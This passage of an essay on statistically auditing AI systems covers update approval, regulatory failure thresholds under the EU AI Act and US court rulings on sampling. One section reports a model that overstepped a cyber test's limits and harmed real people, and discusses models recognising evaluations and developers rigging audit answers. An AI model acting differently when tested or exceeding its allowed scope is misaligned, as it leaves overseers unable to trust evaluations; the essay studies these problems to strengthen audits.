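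Factories could also use a fairly weak normal plan, because a supplier's earlier lots helped predict the quality of the next one. That assumption is much less reliable for a new AI model, which may also reach millions of people at once. The normal audit should therefore already keep the chance of false certification at 5%, and a poor record should only make it stricter.

A certificate also needs an expiry date, because the way people use a system can change even if the system doesn't. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that users adapt to a system's answers and find uses for it that nobody planned. One of their examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day because users got it to post abuse.

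### Approving an update in advance

Thorough audits can take several months, so a developer who updates a system every month could always be running a version that nobody has certified. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes that the developer tell the auditor what kinds of model might replace the current one. The auditor then works out which of them would preserve the audited property, and the developer can switch to any of those.

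Their main example is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. A bank might want to replace a simple loan-approval formula with a neural network without changing the gap between men and women. An earlier method required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on every audited case. But the audit needed so many cases that the new model would be practically identical to the old one.

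In Ajarra and Basu's method, the required number of cases grows only slowly with the number of candidate models. At a 5% error level, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it by less than 60%. Halving the error the auditor will tolerate in the gap quadruples the number of cases. If there are infinitely many candidates, the audit is possible only if there is a limit to how varied their treatment of the two groups can be.

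They tried the method on records of criminal defendants and of students, replacing a simple statistical model with a small neural network or a set of decision trees. With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students. (The paper's text puts the error below half a point, but its table of results gives these larger figures.)

Ajarra and Basu show that the approach extends from fairness to error rates, which are closer to what a certificate needs, but they leave language models to future work. The approach requires a description of all the models the developer might use next, and it is hard to see how anyone could give a useful description for a language model that doesn't exist yet.

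### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Models from other companies gave similar results.

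Newer Claude models attacked less, but the Institute reported in October that their output also stated more often that they were being tested. The Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated.

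Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way everywhere. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) draws this distinction and complains that Anthropic has published much more about recognition than about its effects. Anthropic's automated check found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the model behave.

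A model that recognises a test could behave better or worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence that a model may behave worse when it decides that nobody real will be hurt, and they advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even then. A false certification becomes more likely when the model behaves better in the test than in use.

Random sampling doesn't solve this problem. It can make the questions in the test typical of real questions, but the model still receives all of them during a test. If the model recognises a share r of the trials and never fails on those, then 299 clean trials exclude only failure rates in use above

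1% / (1 − r)

The limit is 2% if the model recognises half the trials and 10% if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises all of them, a clean result sets no limit, however many trials the auditor adds. The auditor usually doesn't know r. Anthropic's 43% can't be used as its value, because that figure comes from scenarios built for an audit and includes choices that may have been for the worse.

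### The Volkswagen precedent

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

If a regulator had picked 10,000 of these cars at random and tested them all in the laboratory, they would have passed. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving a few cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval procedure.

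Volkswagen's software recognised tests because people designed it to. An AI model may learn to do so during training without anyone intending it, so an auditor can't rule this out by establishing that the developer is honest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Testing closer to real use

Auditors can make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment built by the Institute. None of the tested models could reliably distinguish its records from records of real use, but the study still lists recognition of tests among its limitations. Keeping the test items secret also helps, because the developer then can't train the model on them, but a model may still recognise an unfamiliar question as a test.

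The closest equivalent of a road test is a random sample of real conversations. An auditor could draw 299 of last month's conversations with the hospital's chatbot and have people read them. The model had no test to recognise, and the conversations form a finite list, like the ballots in a box. The auditor still has to check that the list is complete, and patients may not want strangers to read what they wrote. The method also cannot protect the first users, because there are no real conversations to sample until the system is in use.

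Vadlamani and colleagues want this checking to continue for as long as a system is in use, and they treat it as a statistical problem of detecting violations of a stated limit. For a 1% limit, an auditor could keep a running score, as in BRAVO, that doubles with every failure and shrinks by about 1% with every acceptable conversation. An alarm goes off if the score reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening for a system within the limit. If the system fails 2% of the time from the start, the score reaches 20 after roughly 850 conversations on average.

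A long record of good performance makes this alarm slow. If the system fails 0.5% of the time for 10,000 conversations and then starts failing 2% of the time, the score will have fallen so low that it typically takes about 18,000 more conversations to reach 20. The auditor can reset the score to 1 every month, but each month then carries a new risk of a false alarm, up to 5%. For a system exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year could be almost half.

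Someone also has to decide which uses of the system the audit covers. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a system can fail badly because people use it in ways its developer never intended, and that an audit limited to reasonable use must first define "reasonable". The correct answers needed to judge the system's outputs may also arrive late or not at all. For example, a doctor might learn only weeks later that a chatbot's advice was wrong.

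### When the developer adjusts the answers

An auditor who tests a system through the developer's interface also has to trust that ordinary users get the same answers. Regulators often have to announce an audit beforehand, which gives a dishonest developer time to prepare. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation, which reported that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, and removed the advertisements those searches would find. This let Meta avoid a crackdown and the cost of checking all its advertisers.

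A few false answers can spoil an audit. In a fairness audit of 400 people, 200 from each of two groups, two changed answers are enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. A system with a 1% failure rate gives about three bad answers in 299 trials, and a developer who replaced them would get a certificate under the zero-failure rule.

#### Whether clever questions help

An auditor might hope to prevent this by choosing questions well. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that answers the audit honestly and then replaces its model. The new model must give the same answers to the audited questions, since the auditor could ask them again, but can change all the others. The auditor wants to choose questions that minimise how much the gap between two groups can change.

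They prove that if the platform's model can produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. The auditor then can't use the answer for one person to infer the answer for anyone else. Before the auditor asks anything, the gap between the groups can lie anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, a range of 200. After the auditor has asked about 10% of the people in each group, the platform can still move the gap within a range of 180. The auditor can reduce that range only by asking about more people.

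Better questions can help if the auditor knows what type of model the platform uses and that type is simple enough. In experiments on three datasets, simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the larger datasets. The most flexible models allowed almost the full range of manipulation on two of the three. Language models are far more flexible than the models tested, so an auditor who can only send questions shouldn't expect better ones to prevent manipulation by developers. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

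#### What the developer doesn't know

Private information also helps the auditor. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) have the auditor collect cases with known correct answers. A platform that changes its answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong, so the auditor becomes suspicious if the platform makes more mistakes than a good system would. The cases have to stay secret, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows what the auditor will compare its answers with can always find answers that look both fair and honest.

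Even secret cases have limited power. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the audits to as many as 5,000 cases, the gap a platform could hide shrank to zero in one of the four examples shown, but some unfairness stayed hidden in the other three. The exception was a task of telling whether a person was smiling, which is so easy that honest models make few mistakes and changed answers stand out. Many questions to a chatbot are more like the other three tasks, because even good systems differ in how they answer.

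The auditor can also hide which answers it checks. In the method that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose, the developer first commits to answers for a large set of cases. The auditor then reads a random part of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps the developer from learning which ones were read. A cheating developer therefore has to change answers throughout the set to be fairly sure of passing. The auditor also includes some cases whose real answers it already knows, for example from using the service as an ordinary customer, and catches the developer if any of those answers has changed.

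The table shows the calculated chance of catching a developer who hides half of the real gap, when the auditor has 50 such known cases.

| Dataset and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Audit with hidden selection |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the selection roughly doubles the chance of detection in the last two rows, but doubling a 1.5% chance still leaves detection unlikely. The gap there was already below one percentage point and one group was very small, so the developer had to change only a few answers. The cryptography takes under four seconds per retrieval, even from an eight-gigabyte database.

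The developer still knows the large set and could make the system behave well on all of it. If the set isn't typical of real use, passing is weak evidence of how the system behaves outside it. The method also doesn't protect against a model that recognises test questions by itself, because the model has to answer them before the auditor makes a selection.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that any single audit is limited, because a platform can make its model worse as soon as the auditor leaves. A simple remedy is to run spot checks through ordinary customer accounts, which can continue for as long as the certificate lasts.

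### What to do without a full count

If an AI auditor's trials end badly or without a decision, the auditor can only use substitutes for a full hand count, and somebody has to pay for each of them.

| Substitute | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse release | Lost sales, and lost benefits if the system was in fact good | The developer and would-be users |
| Permit a narrower use | New trials for that use, and enforcement of its boundaries | The developer, the regulator and excluded users |
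| Release in stages | Harm from failures that testing missed | The first users and the people around them |
| Permit use while sampling continues | Reviewers' time, loss of privacy and continuing risk | Whoever pays for the reviews, and all users |

Of these options, only refusal keeps the chance of releasing a bad system at the stated 5%, but it also blocks some good systems that are close to the limit.

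Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That restriction didn't result from an audit of this kind. If an auditor narrows the permitted use after a failed test, the old results can't justify the new certificate. Suppose the auditor has run 299 trials in each of 20 settings, and the system fails slightly more than 1% of the time in every setting. There is a 64% chance that at least one setting shows no failures, and the developer would naturally ask for a certificate for that one. The auditor should run fresh trials in whichever setting the developer picks.

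The developer can also add safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company strengthened its protections before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. For certification, a system with new safeguards is a new version and needs its own trials.

A staged release can limit the damage at each step. After 299 clean trials, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%, so a first stage of 10,000 conversations should contain at most about 100 failures. If people check all 10,000 and find none, the bound drops to 0.03%, and a second stage could be 33 times as large with the same limit of about 100 failures. This works only if the first users resemble the later ones and somebody does the checking. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got GPT-6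 Astra first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. That leaves very little time for such a check, and selected organisations may use a model quite differently from the public.

For some harms, 100 failures would be acceptable in exchange for learning more. If the failure is usable help with a biological weapon, even one could be unacceptable, and the regulator should refuse release or restrict the use until there is better evidence.

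Continued sampling under supervision suits systems whose failures are minor and easy to reverse. Users should at least know that the system has only provisional permission. The permission also needs an end date, like the military's old limit on tightened inspection. Without one, a system could stay in use for years on evidence that was never strong enough to certify it. Even with an end date, a hospital may have reorganised its work around a chatbot by the time the permission expires, which would make it much harder for the regulator to refuse further use.

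## Regulators: who sets the acceptable failure rate

An auditor can calculate that 299 trials without a failure are enough only after somebody has chosen a maximum failure rate of 1% and an error level of 5%. Statistics can't supply either number. European legislators chose such numbers for gas meters, and Colorado's secretary of state chooses them for election audits. The European Union's AI Act requires thresholds for some AI systems but doesn't specify the numbers.

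### What Article 9(8) requires

The Act places its main testing duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing or medical devices. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Paragraph 8 of the European Commission's *Article 9* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) requires testing before the system goes on sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.

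The word "prior" matters because a provider who picks the threshold after seeing the results can always pass. But the paragraph doesn't specify who defines the threshold, how high it may be or how confident the tester must be. Paragraph 5 similarly requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges it.

The missing confidence level alone can make a threshold nearly meaningless. Suppose a provider sets a limit of 1%, runs 100 trials and sees one failure. The observed rate is 1%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 4.7%. The provider could report that the system met its threshold, and paragraph 8 does not specify whether the observed rate or the bound should count.

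*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) explains that in most cases providers may also assess their own compliance. The company that hopes to pass can therefore choose the threshold, run the test and judge the result. Buyers and election officials mostly avoided that arrangement. National authorities can later dispute the threshold, but they have no official figure to compare it with.

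These duties do not apply yet. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

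The amendment did not change the wording of Article 9, but it provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Those guidelines would be a natural place to explain who sets the thresholds and with what confidence.

### Standards without numbers

EU laws on product safety usually state a goal and leave the details to harmonised standards. These standards are voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider who follows them complies with the law. The European Commission has asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including risk management and accuracy.

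The standard on quality management came into force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) matters more for thresholds, but it is still a draft. It went out for comment in May, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as under development. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

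People who want numbers in the standards may have to wait for a later version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track for AI standards. If the response to a draft is positive, the organisations can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version.

The standard on accuracy was still being written in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers, because standards committees usually avoid value judgments and experts don't agree on acceptable error rates. The draft standard on risk management suggests this prediction is right.

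Researchers who turn the Act into practical checks have not set a maximum failure rate either. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists one test under accuracy and uncertainty, which checks whether a model's confidence scores match its performance. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time would do perfectly on that test despite being wrong in four cases out of ten.

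It is also doubtful whether a standards committee should choose the acceptable failure rate. In 2025 someone complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the committee writing the AI standards did not publish its members' names or its minutes, and that big technology companies dominated it. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but still asked for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A committee can reasonably decide in private how to calculate a confidence bound, but how much harm patients or job applicants must accept is a public question.

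### Four choices behind "appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices a provider must make before this phrase has a definite meaning. Their example is software that looks for melanoma in photographs of moles.

The provider has to choose which errors to measure. Among 10,000 people of whom 20 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8% of the time but misses all 20. The provider would detect this failure by measuring the share of melanomas missed, but not by measuring the share of alarms that are false, because the program never raises an alarm.

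Most providers will care about both missed cancers and false alarms, so they also have to balance the two. They can combine both errors into a single score, but the weight each one gets is then hidden in the formula. Separate figures are easier to understand, but each needs its own limit.

Choosing the test data also takes judgement. A provider may match the sample to the patients' ages, sexes and ethnic groups one at a time and still include too few black women to notice that the software fails them. And if one patient supplies several photographs, the provider has to decide whether to sample photographs or patients.

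Doctors' performance seems a natural basis for the limit on the failure rate, but the provider could pick the average dermatologist or the best one. The limit also depends on how the software is used. If it replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should do better than dermatologists do. If it only adds a check for people who would otherwise see just their family doctor, a lower standard may be enough.

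They conclude that uniform thresholds can't work for the many uses the Act covers, and that providers should document their reasons instead. They are right that no single number suits both hiring tools and mole scanners. But a regulator could still set a number for one use, such as the share of melanomas that software may miss when it replaces a dermatologist's check. If regulators required only documentation, two companies could sell the same kind of scanner with very different limits, and few patients would read the paperwork.

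### Levy and Perl's proposal

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes moving this choice from providers to a public authority, which would set and publish the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it covers. The developer would then test the system against that rate with a statistical tool. Levy and Perl compare the choice to a speed limit, which a society sets knowing that some people will still die in accidents at legal speeds. They call for the public to deliberate about acceptable rates and for standards bodies to then write the results into enforceable standards.

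This would fill most of the gaps in Article 9(8). Everyone would know who chose the number, and an outsider could repeat the test. The weaknesses are in the example limit and the tool.

#### One failure in a billion

Levy and Perl's example limit, borrowed from aviation, is one failure in a billion, with 99% confidence. The zero-failure rule would require about 4.6 billion clean trials. They propose calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to fall from the true average, but they never give the result. For a margin t and an error level a, the inequality requires

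n ≥ ln(1/a) / (2t²)

With an error level of 1% and a margin of one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10^18. A computer running a billion trials per second would take 73 years. n is this large because the formula divides by the square of the margin and does not account for failures being rare. Even for a margin of 1% at 95% confidence, it requires about 15,000 trials, compared with 299 under the zero-failure rule.

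#### How the tool gets round this

The tool, called RoMA, can estimate a failure rate without observing any failures. It starts with an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records how confident the system was in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tool can calculate how often a score would exceed a threshold considered dangerous. It can then estimate a rate such as one in a billion from a thousand copies.

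That figure describes a part of the curve the sample never reached. On a normal curve, one value in a billion lies about six standard deviations above the average, but the highest of 1,000 scores is typically a little over three above it. Suppose one altered copy in 100,000 has a glare pattern that makes the system fail. A sample of 1,000 copies would miss it 99% of the time, and the tool could report a failure rate 10,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the tool would falsely certify an unsafe system if it missed a narrow weakness like this.

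They also acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a normal distribution, even after the tool rescales them. When researchers tested language models with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality check. Levy and Perl suggest changing the range of inputs until the scores fit, for example by swapping in words with similar meanings instead of adding typing errors. The certificate would then not cover typing errors, which patients make when they write to a hospital's chatbot.

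The tool's estimates were within 1% of exact counts for a small network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, and within 0.17 percentage points for typing errors. That is accurate enough for a limit of 5%, but if the limit is one in a billion, even an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times the limit.

#### From one image to all of them

The results so far concern copies of a single image. To cover a whole category, such as pictures with pedestrians, an extension called gRoMA repeats the procedure for a random sample of images, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, that margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so the upper bound can't fall below 1.5% even if the system does perfectly on every image. The bell curve doesn't reduce this margin, and shrinking it to one in a billion would again take 2.3 × 10^18 images.

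The procedure also uses only images that the system classified correctly before they were altered. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 in clear pictures could still get a certificate, because the pictures it gets wrong are left out of the calculation.

#### The braking example

Levy and Perl apply their method to a car's automatic emergency brake, but only as an illustration. They report no measured failure rate and leave tests of a deployed system to future work. The units also differ, since the limit is one failure in a billion hours of operation and the test counts altered images. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every misread picture counted as a failure, the limit per picture would be about one in 100 trillion. But a real brake may use many pictures before it acts, so somebody would have to work out how often misread pictures lead to a missed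 stop.

The risk budget in this example deserves wider use. Levy and Perl divide the total limit into an allowance for each cause of failure, weighted by how often that cause arises. If a fifth of the questions put to a hospital's chatbot concern medicines, and the overall limit is 1%, the hospital could allow a failure rate of 0.5% on those questions and 1.125% on the rest.

An authority could also adopt the first half of the proposal without the tool. It could publish a failure rate limit of 1% and an error level of 5%, and let auditors use 299 trials without a failure or any other valid plan. It shouldn't copy aviation's rate of one in a billion, because aircraft makers don't establish that rate by sampling alone and must also follow strict rules for developing software.

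### Bills in the US Congress

American regulators have no official number to use either. Levy and Perl note that NIST, in its risk management framework, asks organisations to define how much risk they tolerate, but the framework is voluntary. In early 2026 the United States had no binding federal law on AI.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it couldn't impose a binding failure rate. The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unless Congress writes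 a failure rate and a confidence level into the final law, the people who approve or block models will have to choose both.

### Deriving a limit from costs

A regulator who needs to set an acceptable failure rate could start with the consequences of the two possible mistakes. This fits AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

Take the hospital's chatbot again, with invented figures. Each answer saves €2 compared with a telephone line staffed by nurses. Each failure costs €200 on average, mostly in harm to patients, after subtracting the cost of the mistakes that nurses would have made. If the failure rate is p, the average gain per question in euros is

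2 − 200p

The gain is zero when p is 1%, so that is the natural limit. Above it, the hospital and its patients together would be better off with the nurses. If a failure cost €20,000, the limit would be 0.01%, and an auditor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Costs can also determine how strict the test should be. Suppose half of the chatbots submitted by developers fail 2% of the time, the other half fail 0.5% of the time, and each would answer a million questions. Passing a bad one then loses €2 million, and refusing a good one gives up a €1 million gain. The table shows the results if the auditor runs 299 trials.

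| Failures allowed | Bad systems that pass | Good systems refused | Average loss per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 78% | €391,000 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 44% | €237,000 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 19% | €156,000 |
| 3 | 15% | 6.5% | €183,000 |
| 4 | 29% | 1.8% | €294,000 |

Allowing two failures is cheapest. The zero-failure rule costs more than twice as much because it rejects most of the good systems. Running 1,000 trials and allowing ten failures lowers the average loss further, to about €17,000, so the 701 extra trials are worth up to €139,000.

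But the cheapest plan doesn't support a certificate for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. After two failures in 299 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.1%. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 42% chance of passing. Passing such a system does no damage in this calculation because it breaks even, but a patient who had read "below 1%" on the certificate would feel misled. The regulator should either print the higher figure or pay for a larger test.

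The answer also depends on the assumed mix of good and bad systems and, most of all, on the cost assigned to a failure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system is ethically controversial, but any limit a regulator sets implies such a comparison. For this chatbot, a limit of 5% would make sense only if a failure cost no more than €40. Calculating the implied cost of a failure is a useful check on any limit, including one that a committee chose for other reasons.

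### Objections to a numerical limit

If a chatbot answers a million questions a year, a 1% limit on failures permits 10,000 of them. One objection is that such a limit makes those failures seem acceptable. A developer whose system fails 0.2% of the time might save money by letting the rate rise to 0.9%, which the law would still allow. American military contractors reportedly reasoned similarly about acceptable quality levels.

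But failures also happen where no limit exists, and then the developer alone decides how many are too many. Article 9 also guards against complacency by requiring providers to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, whatever threshold they meet. The test can also discourage a developer from letting the failure rate rise towards the limit. Under the zero-failure rule with 299 trials, a system with a 0.2% failure rate has a 55% chance of passing, while one with a 0.9% failure rate has only a 7% chance.

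The comparison with speed limits is less reassuring than Levy and Perl suggest. Most people who accept the danger of fast roads also travel on them, but a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects gets no share of the employer's savings. Levy and Perl do insist that the process for choosing a rate be defensible to the people affected, which in practice means the regulator should count those people's losses in full and hear from them before setting the rate.

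Another objection is that an average hides who is harmed. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's conversations are in Welsh, and it fails in 30% of those but in only 0.2% of the others. Its overall failure rate is about 0.8%, which is within the limit, even though the service is unreliable for Welsh speakers.

A regulator could instead set a separate limit for each group. The Act already takes a step towards this by requiring providers to report accuracy for particular groups and consider the effects on children and other vulnerable people. But separate limits require many more trials. With ten groups, the zero-failure rule takes 2,990 trials, and a system that fails only 0.1% of the time in every group has a 5% chance of passing all ten tests. The auditor would need larger samples that allow a few failures. The number of groups also grows quickly when age, sex and language are combined.

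No regulator has the resources to test every possible group separately, so somebody has to decide which groups get their own limit. That list should be public before testing starts, like the limit itself, because a group left off it is covered only by the limit on the average failure rate.

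## Courts: when sampling evidence is accepted and what a certificate is worth

A regulator can allow a chatbot onto the market knowing that some of its answers will be wrong. But if one of those answers harms a patient who then sues, a judge has to decide about that answer and that patient, however accurate the chatbot is on average. American judges have ruled on sampling evidence for decades, mostly in disputes over bills, wages and medicines. They accept it more readily when the question is how much one party owes in total than when the outcome depends on facts about one person.

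### Medicare claims

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, pays companies to nurse patients at home. The US health department suspected three of these companies of billing for visits that Medicare doesn't cover. It reviewed a sample of each company's paid claims, worked out what share it should have refused, and applied that share to all of the company's paid claims.

| Company | Claims under review | Claims sampled | First demand |
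|---|---|---|---|
| Chaves County | over 1,000 | 200 | about $47,000 |
| Albuquerque | over 2,000 | 200 | about $138,000 |
| Bayonne | over 10,000 | 320 | over $1.5 million |

In *Chaves County Home Health Service, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1991), the companies argued that the law entitled them to a decision on every claim. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed, because the department had decided each claim individually before paying it and the law didn't forbid sampling afterwards. The companies could also contest any claim in the sample, which they did with some success, or challenge the statistics, which they never did. Under the department's policy, a projection from the sample creates only a presumption, which the company then has to disprove. It could do so with its own random sample.

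The companies objected that the samples averaged less than 10% of the claims. This objection is weak because, as with ballots, a sample's precision depends far more on its size than on the share of the total it covers. With 320 random claims, the department could estimate the share of bad claims to within about 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The D.C. Circuit said the companies' argument about the statute made the case close, and it ruled for the department partly because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this deference in 2024. It left older rulings in place, but a new regulator that wants to fine AI developers based on a sample would be safer with a law that explicitly allows it.

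### Wal-Mart and "Trial by Formula"

In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a lawsuit on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former female employees, which alleged that the company discriminated against women in pay and promotions. A lower court had suggested picking a random set of claims, deciding which were valid and how much back pay each was worth, and projecting the results to everyone else. Judges had used this method before in a case against the estate of former Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos, where they used 137 claims to set compensation for 9,541 people.

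The justices unanimously rejected this approach, calling it "Trial by Formula". Under US discrimination law, an employer doesn't owe a worker back pay if it can show a lawful reason for its decision about her, and a procedural rule for group lawsuits can't take away that defence.

No one had drawn the sample in the Wal-Mart case yet, and a larger one wouldn't have helped. Suppose 60% of 1,000 randomly chosen claims had been valid. The true share would very probably be within three percentage points of that, so the total would be about right. But nobody would know which women outside the sample had valid claims, and Wal-Mart could never have given its reasons for its decisions about them. This mattered less in the Medicare cases, because each company owed one sum to one creditor.

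The majority also dismissed a sociologist's testimony that Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to bias, because he couldn't estimate how often stereotypes had affected its decisions. So judges do want failure rates when the dispute is about a general practice.

### Tyson's missing records

Workers at a Tyson pork plant in Iowa had to put on protective gear before their shifts and take it off afterwards. Tyson kept no record of how long this took. An expert for the workers analysed 744 videotaped observations and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 minutes in a third. A second expert added these averages to the recorded hours of 3,344 workers to see who had worked more than 40 hours a week and was owed overtime. By this method, 212 of them had no claim.

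In *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict for the workers, although Tyson objected that they wore different gear and took different amounts of time to put it on and take it off. The majority asked whether each worker could have relied on the study when suing alone. Each could, because they did similar work in the same plant under the same pay policy, and Tyson had failed in its legal duty to keep records. Tyson could still defend itself by showing that the study was inaccurate. The women at Wal-Mart, by contrast, worked under many different managers, so a sample of other women's experiences would have proved little in any one woman's case.

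Justice Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that some workers took about half a minute to put on gear at their lockers and others took over ten minutes. His objection is serious because an average can be wrong for nearly everyone. But without the study, Tyson would have gained from its failure to keep records. An AI developer that deletes its chatbot's conversations could face a similar argument. The ruling rests on wage law, however, and judges might not extend it.

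### Testing a batch again until it passes

The generic drug maker Barr Laboratories tested a small sample from each batch, such as 20 ground-up tablets. When a result fell outside the permitted range and the laboratory couldn't find a mistake, two more analysts tested the same sample. If both of their results and the average of all three were acceptable, Barr released the batch. The FDA argued that a single bad result should fail a batch unless someone could show that the result was invalid.

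In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc.* (1993), Judge Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey called it "extreme" to reject a batch over one bad tablet in a million, but he also ruled that two good results don't cancel a bad one. For example, if the permitted range is 90 to 110, results of 89, 91 and 91 average just above 90, but the company should still test further. An FDA inspector had testified that five good results out of six wouldn't be enough, though seven out of eight might be.

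Wolin required companies to investigate before retesting and to decide in advance when testing would end. They could resample the batch only in limited circumstances, such as when they had evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative. The FDA incorporated the ruling into its guide for inspecting drug laboratories, according to the Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*.

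He left the number of retests to scientific judgment, case by case. That is reasonable for a chemist looking for a broken instrument, but it makes the chance of passing a bad batch impossible to calculate. An AI auditor who wants to state an error level has to set the whole procedure in advance.

Barr's rule would discard many real failures in an AI audit. Suppose a chatbot fails 2% of the time because one question in ten gets a bad answer 20% of the time. The developer treats each failure as a possible mistake by the automated judge, asks the question twice more, and discards the failure if both new answers are fine. Both are fine 64% of the time, so the recorded failure rate drops to 0.72%. The chance of 299 trials without a recorded failure then rises from 0.2% to about 12%. A developer who suspects a mistake by the judge should have a person reread the original answer instead.

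### What judges look for in a sample

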